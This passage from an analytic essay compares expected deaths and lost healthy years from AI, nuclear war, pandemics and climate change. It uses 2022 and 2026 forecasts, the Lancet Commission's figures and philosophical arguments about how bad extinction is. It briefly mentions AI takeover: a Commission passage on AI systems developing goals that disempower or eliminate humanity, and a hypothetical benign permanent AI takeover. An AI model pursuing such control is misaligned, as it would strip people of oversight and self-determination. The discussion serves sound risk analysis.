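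The 2022 forecasters' estimates of the chance of a large outbreak were far lower than the model's. In the model, the yearly chance of an outbreak that kills more than 80 million people, about 1% of humanity, is 0.8%. Over 74 years, that becomes 1 − (1 − 0.008)⁷⁴, or about 45%. The superforecasters estimated a 3.63% chance of a natural pandemic of that size, about a twelfth of the model's figure, and the biology experts estimated 8.14%. Even the historical rate that Williams reports, 0.3% to 0.35% a year, is less than half the model's yearly rate.

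If the superforecasters are right, the largest outbreaks hardly ever happen. But even without the simulated outbreaks that kill more than 100 million people, the average is still about 1.36 million deaths a year, or 100 million by 2100. That is more than the superforecasters' totals for AI at *f* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.3.

*When models and reality clash* (2024), a review by the REPPARE research group at the University of Leeds, criticises the model more generally. It argues that the model relies too heavily on outbreaks from before antibiotics, includes outbreaks larger than any in modern history, and counts better detection of outbreaks as an increase in their number. It concludes that the model very probably overestimates average deaths by a large margin, partly because 2.5 million is well above the 1.3 million people who die of tuberculosis each year. This comparison is weak, because the average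 for a rare disaster can be high even if nobody dies of it in most years.

The point about old data is stronger, because the average death toll depends heavily on whether the 1918 influenza is included. According to Madhav and colleagues, that pandemic killed up to 5% of humanity, which would be 400 million people today. One such pandemic per century would average 4 million deaths a year. Covid-19, by comparison, directly killed some 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021, and it was more severe than the influenza pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009. If each of these four had killed 12 million people, the average over a century would be about half a million deaths a year, or 37 million by 2100.

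The lower average is probably too low, because a single century could easily pass without an outbreak that occurs once in two hundred years, and in the model such rare outbreaks cause 40% of the deaths. The upper average is probably too high, because antibiotics, intensive care and vaccines would now be available in a repeat of 1918. The superforecasters' figures imply 44 to 72 million expected deaths from AI, which natural pandemics would match if they averaged only 0.6 to 1 million deaths a year. The AI specialists' figures imply 312 to 456 million, which natural pandemics would match only at 4.2 to 6.2 million a year, well above the model's figure.

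Madhav and colleagues' model covers natural outbreaks, so deaths from engineered pathogens have to be added to its estimate. With *f* between 0.1 and 0.3, the formula gives 7 to 20 million expected deaths from engineered pathogens using the superforecasters' figures and 96 to 128 million using the biology experts'.

### Deaths from climate change

The best-known projection for climate change is about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. The World Health Organization's *Quantitative risk assessment of the effects of climate change on selected causes* (2014) compares a future on a medium-high emissions path (A1b) with one that has the same population and economic growth but the climate of 1961–1990. For 2030, it attributes 95,000 deaths to child undernutrition, 60,000 to malaria, 48,000 to diarrhoea and 38,000 to heat among elderly people. If the yearly total stayed at 250,000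 from 2027 to 2100, there would be 18.5 million additional deaths.

That figure is almost certainly too low, because the projection leaves out war, migration, water scarcity, economic damage and any abrupt change in the climate. Its estimate for heat also looks small beside recent data. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Annual heat-related deaths surge to 546 000 in the last decade* reports an average of 546,000 heat-related deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, including those not caused by human-induced warming. WHO's *Climate change* (2023) cites research that attributes 37% of heat-related deaths to that warming. If that share applies worldwide, warming already kills about 200,000 people a year through heat alone.

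Climate Impact Lab's *Climate change could cause 430,000 more deaths annually by 2050* (2026) gives a newer estimate of about 430,000 more deaths a year by 2050 than there would be at historical temperatures. It stresses that the toll will depend on access to electricity, particularly for cooling. Djibouti and Kuwait have similar climates, but the lab projects 55 additional deaths per 100,000 people in Djibouti and 25 in Kuwait, which is much richer.

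Most deaths from climate change could come after 2050. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) added temperature-related deaths to a standard model of the economy and the climate. On the model's baseline emissions path, the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100, causing 83 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2100. On a path that ends net emissions by 2050, warming reaches 2.4°C and causes 9 million. The difference is large because annual deaths rise steeply with temperature, from roughly 100,000 below 2°C of warming to more than 4 million at 4°C.

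Neither path is a forecast. Ord noted that emissions have moved away from the worst standard scenarios, which makes 4.1°C look pessimistic, while full decarbonisation by 2050 would be a remarkable success. The effect of heat on mortality is also uncertain. Bressler's high estimate of deaths per tonne of carbon dioxide is three times the central one, and the low estimate is negative, which means an extra tonne would prevent deaths. Scaling the baseline path's total to match the high estimate would give about 250 million deaths. A revised count of climate deaths worldwide, the Global Burden of Climate Change Study, is in preparation, according to E&E News' *People are dying from climate change. But how many?*.

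### AI against the rest

The table puts the estimates together. Ranges for AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens run from *f* = 0.1 to *f* = 0.3.

| Hazard | Basis | Expected deaths by 2100 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters, 2022 | 44–72 |
| AI | Specialists, 2022 | 312–456 |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters, 2022 | 37–100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists, 2022 | 104–223 |
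| Natural pandemics | Madhav and colleagues' model | 185 |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters, 2022 | 7–20 |
| Engineered pathogens | Specialists, 2022 | 96–128 |
| Climate change | 4.1°C of warming by 2100 | 83 |
| Climate change | 2.4°C of warming by 2100 | 9 |

With the superforecasters' low figures, natural pandemics cause the most expected deaths. AI ranks second if *f* is 0.1 and warming stops at 2.4°C, but fourth if *f* is 0.3 and warming reaches 4.1°C. With the specialists' high figures, AI ranks first in every case. Its lead is small at *f* = 0.1 if natural and engineered diseases count as one hazard, with 312 million expected deaths from AI and 281 million from disease.

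The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 forecasts produce a similar spread. LEAP's experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The forecasts include no figure for extinction. If extinction makes up a quarter of the risk, as it did for the AI specialists of 2022, expected deaths are 52 to 76 million with slow progress and 260 to 380 million with rapid progress. AI therefore ranks well below modelled natural pandemics if progress is slow and well above them if it is rapid. The experts' 5% forecast with no scenario assumed would give 130 to 190 million expected deaths, about level with natural pandemics.

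### Does a 3% risk of extinction settle the matter?

Someone who ranks AI first on extinction could argue that it also leads on expected deaths. The AI specialists gave a 3% chance of extinction, which in a population of 8 billion means 240 million expected deaths, not counting catastrophes with survivors. That is more than the model's total for natural pandemics and Bressler's total for 4.1°C of warming. It is also more than the nuclear specialists' total, unless a nuclear catastrophe kills more than a third of humanity on average.

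The arithmetic is right, so the reply succeeds for anyone who accepts the 3%. Counting expected deaths instead of extinctions does not necessarily lower AI's rank, because a hazard with a large enough chance of killing everyone will rank first on both measures.

But the reply works only if the probability of extinction from AI is close to 3%. Counting deaths from extinction alone, the probability would have to be 2.3% to match the 185 million expected deaths from natural pandemics, and 1.25% to match the superforecasters' 100 million for nuclear weapons. The superforecasters put it at 0.38%, which implies 30 million expected deaths. Hadshar gives lower figures for the best reciprocal scorers, 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, which imply 7 million and 19 million.

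### Which inputs decide the order

AI's expected deaths depend most on the probability of extinction, which is also the least certain figure. Each percentage point adds 80 million expected deaths if it also raises the overall risk of catastrophe. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If every such catastrophe were an extinction, the two figures would imply 1.6 billion and 10 million expected deaths.

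The toll of a nuclear catastrophe is also uncertain, but within narrower limits. Each additional tenth of humanity killed adds about 31 million expected deaths on the superforecasters' figures. The nuclear total rises about sevenfold between a toll of 10% and the famine study's 79%, while the two groups' estimates of existential catastrophe from AI differ by a factor of more than 160. Natural pandemics could kill anywhere from about half a million to several million people a year on average. Outsiders cannot fully check the higher estimates, because Madhav and colleagues treat much of their data and code as commercial secrets. Climate change depends mainly on emissions, which governments can still influence.

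Nuclear weapons' lead over AI in the superforecasters' estimates is fragile. At *f* = 0.3, AI would cause more expected deaths than nuclear weapons if both of its probabilities were 38% higher. The superforecasters' more recent forecasts of when AGI will arrive could justify a much larger increase, if their other views about AI haven't changed.

A reader who is unsure which group to believe can average their totals, weighting each group by how much trust it deserves. At *f* = 0.3, AI overtakes nuclear weapons once the specialists get a weight of 11%, because their figures for AI are much higher. At *f* = 0.5, the weight needed is about 20%. The two groups were about equally accurate on the Forecasting Research Institute's near-term questions, so it is hard to justify giving the specialists less than that. The specialists may have been unusually worried about AI, which would justify reducing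 their weight but not ignoring them.

A simple average lets the highest estimates dominate. The geometric mean, which multiplies two figures and takes the square root, gives them less influence. AI still leads when the geometric mean of the two groups' probabilities is used at *f* = 0.3, with about 181 million expected deaths compared with 147 million for nuclear weapons.

The comparison between AI and natural pandemics is closer. AI exceeds the model's 185 million expected deaths from natural pandemics only if the specialists are given a weight above 29% at *f* = 0.3, or above 53% at *f* = 0.1. If natural pandemics average only 1 million deaths a year, AI matches them with almost no weight on the specialists at *f* = 0.3, and with about 11% at *f* = 0.1.

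## What happens when lost years of healthy life are counted instead of deaths?

A count of deaths gives a five-year-old and an 85-year-old equal weight, and leaves out illness that doesn't kill. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, corrects for both. It adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health, weighted by the severity of the illness. A death 50 years early adds 50 DALYs, while living for 20 years with a condition that takes away a tenth of full health adds 2.

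Counting disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) instead of deaths raises AI relative to climate change. Extinction would kill people of every age, who would lose several decades each on average, whereas heat mostly kills older people. But DALYs also include long-lasting conditions that affect billions of people, and these can outweigh an unlikely catastrophe. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which reported in October 2026, put AI and nuclear war on the same scale as obesity, poor schooling and 13 other threats.

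### How the Commission measured threats

The medical journal *The Lancet* announced the Commission in December 2022. Its co-chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. At the start, IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022) listed the threats as pandemics, climate change, conflict, demographic change, high body mass index and drug-resistant infections. It allowed for others that might emerge but did not name AI.

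The Commission compares threats by "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs from 2025 to 2100. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* defines this as the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario for each threat:

amenable DALYs = expected DALYs in the plausible worst future − expected DALYs in the plausible best future.

"Expected" means the same as in "expected deaths", and "amenable" means that policy could prevent the loss. For climate change, the worst future has 4.4°C of warming and the best about 1.8°C. The worst would lose 1.89 billion more DALYs than the best, according to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026).

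The Commission also arranged the threats in a pyramid. The top level holds the two that it thinks could cause human extinction by 2100: nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious AI. The next level holds 15 "major catastrophic threats", each above 1 billion DALYs, or about the loss from two Covid-19 pandemics. The bottom level holds the many smaller risks to health. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) quotes Kanem describing the billion as the loss forecast in the Commission's reference scenario, while *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) describes it as loss that the world could avoid. A threat that does great harm but has no good remedy could pass the threshold under the first definition and miss it under the second.

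The Commission left asteroids and supervolcanoes off the list because they are so unlikely this century. It also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger. Excluding mirror life is hard to reconcile with ranking AI first, since nobody has built an AI system that could wipe out humanity either, although forecasters had already estimated that risk.

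### Two orders in one report

The table gives the Commission's figures for six of the threats, as Europa Press reports them.

| Threat | Amenable DALYs, 2025–2100 | Place in the pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion | Second level |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion | Second level |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion | Second level |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion | Top level |
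| Nuclear war | 9.35 billion | Top level |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | Second level |

AI shares first place in the pyramid, which sorts threats by their worst outcome. By amenable DALYs it ranks fourth at best, with less than half of obesity's total. A threat belongs in the pyramid's top level if extinction is possible, while the DALY figure also depends on how likely extinction is.

Obesity's first place depends partly on how the Commission grouped the risks. Dockrill notes that the figure includes poor diet and low physical activity as well as high body mass index. If these were separate entries, each might rank below education. The total of 23.1 billion DALYs is about two and a half years of healthy life lost for each of 9 billion people, which few people would call a catastrophe.

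The gap in expected DALYs between AI and nuclear war is small. 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "The Lancet warns: AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity", cites the two totals as evidence that AI is more dangerous. Expected DALYs can't show which is more likely to destroy humanity, because they also count disasters with survivors, but the 2022 tournament's extinction forecasts do support the headline.

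Nuclear war is the only threat in the table that also has an estimate of deaths. Europa Press reports that preventing it could avert about 133 million deaths, after allowing for its probability. That is above the superforecasters' range of 37 to 100 million expected deaths and within the specialists' range of 104 to 223 million. Dividing the table's DALYs for nuclear war by those deaths gives 70 per death, which is high, since few people have 70 years of life left. The DALY total may include hunger and illness among survivors, and a famine would kill many small children.

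Climate change looks much smaller relative to nuclear war when measured in DALYs instead of deaths. In Bressler's model, 4.1°C of warming causes 74 million more deaths by 2100 than 2.4°C does, which is over half the Commission's death toll for nuclear war. The Commission's DALY total for climate change is only a fifth of its total for nuclear war. The comparison is rough because the studies use different methods, but heat deaths among older people would lower the DALY total relative to the number of deaths. Europa Press reports that the Commission's climate figure covers only direct harm that researchers can measure now, and leaves out displacement, drought and mental health effects.

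The Commission also forecast 81 million deaths from conventional war by 2100, mostly in Africa, according to Cribb (2026) in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*. That is more than the 44 to 72 million expected deaths from AI that the superforecasters' figures imply, but far fewer than the 312 million or more that the specialists' figures imply.

### Where the AI figure comes from

The "malicious AI" category includes AI takeover as well as misuse by people. Cribb quotes a passage of the report on "loss of control", in which AI systems develop goals that lead to humanity's disempowerment or elimination. Cribb also lists attacks on governments and financial systems. 凤凰网, however, describes biological weapons as the only route to extinction that the Commission considered.

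The AI category also includes much of the risk from engineered disease. The only pandemics among the 15 second-level threats are "naturally occurring", so a virus that someone designs with AI's help counts towards AI.

The Commission had no historical record from which to estimate the chance of extinction, so it used forecasts. According to Anderson, its report cites the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% and AI specialists put it at 3%. Those forecasts were four years old when the Commission reported.

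A rough calculation shows how much depends on which estimate one uses. It is an illustration, not the Commission's method. Suppose extinction would kill 9 billion people and cost each of them 40 years of healthy life. The loss would be 360 billion DALYs, more than the 246 billion that the Commission expects from all disease and injury between 2025 and 2100. Multiplying by the probability of extinction gives the expected loss:

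- at 0.4%, 360 billion × 0.004 ≈ 1.4 billion DALYs;
- at 3%, 360 billion × 0.03 ≈ 10.8 billion DALYs.

AI would match obesity's 23.1 billion lost years of healthy life at a probability of about 6.4%. It would rank below climate change on the superforecasters' estimate and stay fourth on the specialists' estimate.

The figure of 40 years lost per death is also an assumption. At the 70 DALYs per death implied by the Commission's nuclear figures, the totals rise to 2.5 billion and 18.9 billion, and AI would match obesity at a 3.7% chance of extinction. The totals would fall if extinction came late in the century and the count stopped in 2100, since only ten lost years would be counted for someone killed in 2090.

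More than one set of inputs would produce the Commission's own figure of 10.4 billion. If each death counts as 40 lost years, the figure corresponds to an extinction risk of 2.9%, close to the specialists' estimate. If each death counts as 70, it corresponds to about 1.7%, halfway between the two groups' estimates. Either match could be a coincidence, because a full estimate would add disasters with survivors and subtract any risk that policy can't remove.

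The superforecasters' figure is only just high enough for AI to qualify as a major threat by DALYs. If each death takes away 40 years, any extinction risk below 0.28% means an expected loss of less than 1 billion DALYs. The best-scoring superforecasters of 2022 gave 0.088%, or about 0.3 billion DALYs. If they are right, and disasters with survivors add little, AI is at the top of the pyramid even though its expected loss is smaller than that of any threat on the level below.

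### What newer forecasts would change

Some recent personal estimates would put AI far ahead of obesity. Evan Hubinger gives a chance of more than 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade, which Anderson points out is over three times what the AI specialists of 2022 gave for the rest of the century. In the illustration, Hubinger's estimate comes to more than 36 billion DALYs, and Elon Musk's 20% chance of "annihilation" would come to 72 billion. The calculation can't include the 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave of things going "really, really badly", because he didn't specify that anyone would die.

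A survey is a better guide to what experts in general think than the views of Hubinger and Musk, which made news. The table converts the LEAP experts' 2026 forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 into DALYs, again assuming that extinction makes up a quarter of the risk and that other AI catastrophes kill between 10% and 30% of humanity.

| LEAP experts' forecast | DALYs at 40 years per death | DALYs at 70 years per death |
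|---|---|---|
| No scenario assumed (5%) | 6–9 billion | 10–15 billion |
| Rapid progress (10%) | 12–17 billion | 20–30 billion |

By these totals, AI ranks behind obesity in most cases. AI could rank first if progress is rapid, each death counts as about 70 DALYs, and policy could remove nearly all of the risk. When no scenario is assumed, the experts' forecast gives a total for AI fairly close to the one the Commission published, even though the Commission relied on much older forecasts. Newer surveys therefore support ranking AI among the larger threats, but they don't clearly put it first.

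Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, rejects such percentages altogether. According to 凤凰网, she considers a 10% or 20% chance of extinction unscientific because nobody can falsify or verify it. She was responding to the AI companies' warnings, but her objection applies equally to the 0.4% and the 3%. The Commission concedes part of the objection by calling its conclusion about the two extinction threats "tenuous", as Cribb reports.

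The objection is a good reason to publish a range instead of a single total, but a weaker reason to leave AI out. Leaving AI out amounts to assuming its expected loss is zero, which nobody can verify either. The Commission has proposed a permanent monitor to track the threats and update its findings, which would at least let it replace the 2022 forecasts.

### Why "amenable" favours known remedies

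A large threat scores low on the Commission's measure if nobody knows how to reduce it. Suppose AI's extinction risk is 3% under the worst plausible policies and 2% under the best. At 40 years per death, the expected loss in the worst case is 10.8 billion DALYs, but policy could prevent only a third of that, so AI's score is 3.6 billion. If researchers then found safety methods that cut the best-case risk to 0.1%, the score would rise to 10.4 billion and AI would move up the list, even though the worst-case risk would still be 3%.

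This scoring favors obesity and smoking because public health researchers have decades of evidence about what reduces them. Estimating how much a treaty or a safety rule would lower the risk from AI takes much more guesswork. *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026), a report from the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com, relays the Commission's view that there are practical ways to reduce each of the 17 risks. That may be true of AI, but the score depends on how much they would reduce the risk.

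Kanem called the Commission's definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive" and said that it covered the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change. Murray said that the estimates show how much loss the world could avoid in each area. Read that way, the table ranks opportunities to improve health rather than dangers. It leaves out what each remedy would cost, so it doesn't show where money would do the most good.

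The totals also overlap, so Dockrill warns against adding them together. Better schooling reduces obesity and smoking, for instance, so some of the same healthy years count under several threats. A threat with many indirect effects on health, such as inequality, can score very high when years are counted this way, while most of AI's score comes from events that have never happened.

### Losses that DALYs leave out

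Someone who is never born loses no years of life, so the 360 billion DALYs in the illustration cover only people alive when extinction happens. The measure also counts slower population growth as a gain, because fewer people means less disease. The Commission's education figure includes this effect. According to Dockrill, better education lowers the total burden partly by improving health and partly by slowing population growth. Extinction would also end all later disease, and a DALY count would leave out the lives that future people would otherwise have lived.

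DALYs also leave out loss of control, unless it makes people ill or kills them. If AI systems took permanent control and cured diseases without harming anyone, the DALY total would fall, and by this measure the takeover would be an improvement in public health.

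## Should extinction count for more than the deaths it includes?

Counting expected deaths treats extinction only as 8 billion deaths. On the superforecasters' 2022 figures, that ranks nuclear weapons ahead of AI if a typical catastrophe with survivors kills 30% of humanity. Many philosophers think extinction would be much worse than the deaths it includes, because no later generation would live. If extinction is slightly more than twice as bad as those deaths, AI ranks first again. Others reply that people who are never born lose nothing, and on their view nuclear weapons still rank ahead of AI.

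### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and one that kills 100%. He expected most people to say that the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

His reason was that only the last outcome would end human history, which could be very long. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second. The argument assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would recover. Thorstad opens his blog post *High Risk, Low Reward* with the same comparison and accepts that they probably would.

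Counting extinction for more than the deaths it includes also requires a reason to value the future history that would be lost, and Parfit thought two very different groups had one. Classical utilitarians care about the sum of happiness, which extinction would greatly reduce. Other people care little about that sum but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in these areas would probably come in future centuries. Parfit had particular hopes for non-religious ethics, which many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

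With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and the 100% war kills only 80 million more. The second difference is greater only if extinction is worse than 15.84 billion deaths. Let *k* be how bad extinction is relative to 8 billion deaths. Then *k* is 1 for someone who cares only about the deaths, and above 1.98 for someone who agrees with Parfit that the second difference is greater. His phrase "very much greater" suggests a value well above 1.98.

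### Counting future lives

Nick Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, if an average star could support 10 billion people, each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies would forgo more than 10 trillion lives. He argued that utilitarians should still put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would forgo only a tiny fraction of the possible future lives, while extinction would forgo all of them. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

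Ten years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* used a far more cautious figure of a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. If each life lasts about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, and *k* would be about 1.25 million. The calculation rests on Bostrom's stated moral premises that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it happens and whether or not the person already exists.

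A further premise is that people should multiply value by probability even when the probability is tiny. On that basis, Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives. He proposed that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he called "maxipok". A reader who distrusts calculations with such tiny probabilities can reject the rule and still accept a *k* of 10.

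Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill apply similar reasoning to public spending in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argue that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They use the cost-effectiveness of antimalarial bednets as a rough upper limit on the good a given sum could do in the near future, and argue that other spending can do more good through its expected effects on the far future.

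Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley give the two main premises in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. They are that an astronomical number of people could exist in the future, and that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. The conclusion also requires that people can deliberately change the far future. That is easier to believe of preventing extinction than of most other projects, because extinction is permanent. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the argument also assumes extinction would be bad on balance. They give 10¹⁶ as a typical low estimate of the expected number of future lives.

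Strong longtermists can still disagree about what to work on. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against maxipok on the grounds that many other ways of improving the far future rival reducing existential risk in expected value. Ranking AI against nuclear weapons requires much less theory, because it needs only a rough value for *k*.

### How much extra weight puts AI first?

Multiplying the extinction term of the expected-deaths formula by *k* gives each hazard a weighted total. As before, *f* is the average share of humanity that a catastrophe with survivors kills. If *f* is the same for both hazards, the superforecasters' figures put AI and nuclear weapons level when

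0.38*k* + 1.75*f* = 0.074*k* + 3.926*f*, so *k* = 2.176*f* ÷ 0.306 ≈ 7.1*f*.

| Average toll of a catastrophe with survivors | *k* at which AI overtakes nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 14% of humanity | 1.0 |
| 30% | 2.1 |
| 60% | 4.3 |
| 79% (the largest war in the famine study) | 5.6 |

If nuclear catastrophes killed 79% of people on average and AI catastrophes with survivors killed 10%, the break-even weight would be 9.6. On these figures it can't exceed about 12.3, even if nuclear wars killed nearly everyone. AI would overtake the 185 million expected deaths from modelled natural pandemics at a weight (*k*) of about 4.7 if AI catastrophes with survivors killed 30% of people (*f* = 0.3), and about 5.6 if they killed 10%. All these weights are far smaller than Bostrom's 1.25 million.

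On the specialists' figures, AI ranks ahead of nuclear weapons at every *k* from 1 upwards, as long as *f* is the same for both. The moral question therefore matters most to people who trust the superforecasters. Their extinction forecast is five times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons, and if it were no higher, extra weight on extinction could never put AI ahead. The best-scoring superforecasters gave AI a much lower extinction risk, 0.088%. Combining that with the nuclear figures of all superforecasters raises the break-even weight at *f* = 0.3 from 2.1 to 47. The top scorers' own break-even weight is probably lower than 47, because they tended to give lower forecasts for nuclear weapons too.

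Using the same *k* for both hazards also ignores the possibility that AI systems that killed everyone would build a civilisation of their own, whereas a nuclear war that killed everyone would leave none. Bostrom defines "humanity" as intelligent life originating on Earth, which could include such AI systems, but he warns that intelligence alone does not guarantee anything people have reason to value. If these successors would supply some of the value that humanity would have created, extinction by AI deserves a lower *k*. But when *k* is very large, AI still ranks above nuclear war on the superforecasters' figures unless the successors would supply more than about 80% of the lost value.

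### Do people who are never born lose anything?

On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) discusses a third child whom Roberts could have had but didn't. If that child's absence is no loss to anyone, the absence of billions of later people is no loss either. Extinction is then as bad as the deaths it includes, so *k* is 1 and the ranking by expected deaths doesn't change.

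Bostrom worked out what this means for a utilitarian in *Astronomical Waste*. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each person alive, a loss he put in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh every other concern. He added that some people alive now might live long enough to benefit from vastly longer lives, which would make dying early a much greater loss. This would make preventing extinction more important, but it would do the same for preventing a nuclear war that killed half of humanity, so it gives little reason to raise *k*.

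The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar position through contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She accepts only the last two, which concern harm to people who exist. The trauma might push *k* a little above 1 if knowing that nobody will come afterwards is worse than living through a disaster that others will survive, but a sudden extinction would not add this trauma.

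Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that contractualism does not itself rule out a claim to be brought into existence, so Finneron-Burns has to add the assumption that merely possible people cannot have one. They are right, but the assumption is natural. A claim normally belongs to somebody, and if humanity dies out, the people who would have had these claims never exist.

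Parfit had already offered a reply to this. If saving a child's life just after it began benefits the child, it would be odd to deny that starting the life did too. Parfit conceded that starting a life can't be *better* for a person than the alternative, because never existing would not have been worse for them. But he argued that it can still be *good* for them, and more so the better the life goes. This gives people a reason to count the benefits of survival to future people without claiming that those who never exist are harmed. Parfit claimed only that this position was defensible. A critic can accept that existing people are lucky to be alive but deny that anyone has a duty to create more people.

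On some views, *k* is below 1. According to Roberts, antinatalists hold that choosing extinction over survival would be obligatory, even if the later people would have been happy and made nobody else worse off. Under a more widely held principle, the Asymmetry, there is a reason not to create miserable lives but no matching reason to create happy ones. Taken alone, it seems to imply that all future misery counts against survival and no future joy counts in favour. Mogensen argues in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the Asymmetry does not support antinatalism.

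### Humanity as something worth keeping

Extinction could be worse than the deaths it includes even if people who are never born lose nothing. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is to maximise the number of happy lives, and the other is that sustaining humanity is the right response to its final value, meaning its value for its own sake. Like Finneron-Burns, Frick denies that the missing happy lives are part of what makes extinction wrong. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, describes the human future as a vast shared project of seeking justice, knowledge and art, to which people owe some loyalty.

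These views make *k* greater than 1 but do not determine by how much, and nobody can multiply humanity's value by 10¹⁶. *k* would reach 2.1 only if losing humanity were as bad as about 9 billion deaths, in addition to the deaths in the extinction itself.

Two invented disasters make that easier to judge. In one, everybody alive becomes sterile but lives a full and contented life, and humanity ends peacefully. In the other, almost everybody dies tomorrow, but a few thousand survivors rebuild civilisation completely. Anyone with a *k* above 2 must think the peaceful ending is worse. Longtermists will readily agree, since the extra weight is modest by their standards. Someone who values humanity for its own sake might well hesitate, and if they prefer the peaceful ending, their *k* is too low to restore AI's lead at *f* = 0.3.

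### If the future is short

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives matter and asks how many to expect. Many people who think preventing extinction has astronomical value also think the risk is high. Thorstad argues that these beliefs are in tension, because if humanity faces a high risk in every century, it will probably not last long.

Suppose the chance of extinction is *r* in each century. Humanity survives one further century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of further centuries:

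(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*.

Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6. If the risk stayed at that level every century, humanity would get through five centuries, on average, before the one in which a catastrophe occurred. A billion-year future would last 10 million centuries.

High risk also limits what safety work can achieve, because people who survive this century still face the next one's danger. If the risk is *r* in every century, surviving this one gives an expected total of 1/*r* centuries, including this one. Removing all of this century's risk therefore saves a sixth of six centuries if the risk is 1 in 6, and a hundredth of a hundred centuries if it is 1 in 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so removing this century's risk is no more valuable when the risk is higher.

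This lowers *k* far below a million but changes AI's rank much less. If 8 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, a century contains 10 billion lives. Five centuries contain 50 billion, and if each of those lives counts as much as a death today, *k* is 1 + 50/8 = 7.25.

| Constant risk per century | Expected further centuries | *k*, if each future life counts as one death |
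|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 1 in 6 | 5 | 7.25 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 12.25 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | about 125 |

With a constant risk of 1 in 6, *k* is well above the break-even points of 2.1 and 4.3. AI leads as long as each future life counts for more than about 18% of a present one at the lower break-even point, or 52% at the higher. If future lives count fully, AI falls behind only when the constant risk exceeds about 52% a century at *f* = 0.3, or 28% at *f* = 0.6.

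A risk of 1 in 6 also doesn't fit the forecasts that put nuclear weapons ahead of AI. The superforecasters gave extinction from any cause a 1% chance by 2100. Someone who shares their views and expects the risk to stay near that level should use something close to the bottom row of the table. Low estimates of risk reduce AI's expected deaths, but they also imply a longer future, which makes extinction worse.

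Longtermists mostly reply that the risk won't stay constant. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, danger is high now but will soon become very low and stay there. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers this the best way to reconcile pessimism about existential risk with the claim that reducing it has astronomical value, but he finds it poorly supported. He concludes that reducing existential risk may still be valuable, though perhaps not astronomically so.

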